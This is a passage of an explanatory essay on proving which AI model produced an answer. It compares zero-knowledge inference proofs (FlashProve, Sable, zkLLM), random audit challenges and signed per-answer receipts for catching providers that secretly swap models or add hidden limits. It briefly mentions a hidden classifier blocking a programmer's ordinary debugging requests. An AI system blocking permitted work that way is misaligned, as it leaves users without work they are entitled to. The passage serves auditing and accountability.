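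1. Software converts the model into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. It also produces a proving key for the lab and a small verification key for the public.
2. The lab runs the benchmark in the normal way and saves the answers.
3. It generates a proof for each answer.
4. It publishes the proofs with the hash of the weights, or combines them into one proof of the overall score, which keeps the individual answers private.
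5. A customer who doubts a later answer can challenge the lab to prove that the same weights produced it.

The public now has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proofs instead of an inspector or a chip maker.

In 2024, generating proofs was too slow to be practical. Each proof covered one token and took 2,781 seconds, even for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that speed, proving 2,000 one-token answers would have taken 64 days on one machine.

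Researchers have since produced proofs of inference for far larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an earlier system, zkLLM. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released on November 2, 2026. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai. The systems ran on different hardware and processed different amounts of text, so their times are only roughly comparable.

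| System | Model and parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 2,781 s for one token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
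| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s for a sample of the computation | 8 MiB | Intended, but the proof of this is unfinished |

FlashProve makes a before-and-after test practical. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes per version. On one H100, proving answers to 2,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens would take about five hours for each version, so testing two versions of a model like Maverick would take less than 12 hours. The 4,000 proofs would fill about 75 GB. Checking one proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a computer with 24 threads could check them all in about an hour.

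According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the most probable one after the given text, which suits multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but by a looser standard, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes as complete. FlashProve also can't check the random choice of words that most services use. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped, but it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a closed model completely, so Sable suits open models.

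Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies with the hardware. FlashProve's version picks a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. For two Qwen3 models, Sable's conversion changed scores on two standard benchmarks by up to 1.7 points, which is close to the two or three points by which careful safety training might lower them. The difference between the old and new snapshots' scores is still informative if the conversion affects both equally, but a tester would have to confirm that it does.

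Errors in the software are another risk. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main properties and to write a slow reference verifier. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that generates the proofs has had no such check. A fault there shouldn't let a false proof pass a correct verifier, but it could expose the model's weights.

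Other methods need fewer resources because they check only part of the calculation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. However, the proof includes the weights on that path, so repeated checks would gradually reveal a secret model. Song's method keeps the sampled weights hidden and works with the ordinary arithmetic that services already use. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof.

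### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if a lab proves that its model scored 80% both before and after an update, customers don't know whether either model is the one answering them. An auditor could check this by applying South and colleagues' challenges to answers picked at random from those customers had already received. If the lab had substituted another model for 1% of answers, 300 random challenges would catch at least one substitution 95% of the time.

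An honest lab might also fail such challenges if it serves the ordinary 16-bit model but can prove only the whole-number version, because the two will soon pick different words. If each token has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. To avoid this, the lab would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone or use a method like Song's, which accepts small rounding differences.

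Proving every answer would be too expensive for a lab. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At the lower figure, proving 1% of answers would add about 72% to a lab's computing bill, and proving 0.1% would add about 7%.

A proof is also only as informative as the questions it covers. A lab could privately run 20 benchmarks, find one on which the model's score had not fallen, and publish a valid proof of that result. An outside tester can prevent this by committing to the questions in advance, but can still overlook a subject. For example, a proof that a model's law and mathematics scores are unchanged would not reveal that a new classifier blocks a programmer's debugging requests.

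Limits that affect few requests are the hardest to find. Zhu and colleagues consider a provider that uses the content of each prompt to decide whether to substitute another model. If a limit affected 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic expected of Fable 5's, an auditor would need about 10,000 random challenges for a 95% chance of finding an affected answer. At FlashProve's speed, those challenges would take roughly 26 hours on one H100 if each exchange fits in 1,024 tokens, which a company could afford. A customer who works on training infrastructure could find an affected answer with fewer challenges by choosing answers that look suspicious.

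Proofs of individual answers could in principle have exposed all three methods that Anthropic described for those limits. If the service had secretly changed the prompt, the answer would not match the customer's request. A steering vector would change the calculation, and extra trained weights would not be part of the committed model. This assumes that the proof covers the complete reply and that Anthropic had not committed in advance to a system with the limits built in. A limit trained into the main weights, like the one Anthropic disclosed for Fable 5.2, would pass every challenge because the committed model produced the answer.

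Safeguard classifiers need separate proofs. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next but says that a provider could commit to them separately. These classifiers are usually much smaller than the main model, so proving that a specific one blocked a request should take less computation than proving that the main model produced an answer.

### A signed receipt for every answer

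A simpler option is a receipt, a short record that the provider would sign with its key and send with each answer. It would describe the system that produced the answer and include hashes of the prompt and answer. The table lists fields that would have helped in disputes described earlier.

| Field on the receipt | Dispute it would have helped to settle |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights that wrote the answer | Whether GPT-5.3-Codex users were getting GPT-5.2 |
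| Version of each classifier, and whether it intervened | What changed when Fable 5 returned in July |
| Hash of the system prompt and version of the harness | When Claude Code began telling the model to write less |
| Effort setting and amount of reasoning | Whether OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's max setting |
| Any other change to the request or calculation | Whether a hidden limit affected a Fable 5 answer |

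Signing a record takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to write an answer. A public log of every valid hash would stop the provider from showing different lists to different customers. If records named the classifier's version, attackers could see when it had changed, which might help them a little. They could not see what it blocks.

Song objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party that customers suspect of cheating. A lab willing to lie in a blog post could also sign a false receipt. But each receipt contains a specific claim about one answer, and the lab can't later deny having made it. Under Fable 5's original limits, Anthropic would have had to disclose each intervention, leave the last field off its receipts, or sign something false thousands of times. A leaked document or a court order could then reveal which receipts were false.

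Random challenges would make receipts much stronger. The lab would sign all its answers and later prove a small, unpredictable share of them, using zero-knowledge proofs or hardware. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave signs the receipt itself, so a customer doesn't have to take the lab's word for which model answered.

No major provider appears to offer such receipts for its general-purpose API. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that a user today "cannot check that the responses came from the specific model" the developer names. Apple comes closer with Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its AI features. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that attest to running it. Some smaller companies that host open-weight models, such as Phala and Tinfoil, also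 offer attested hardware.
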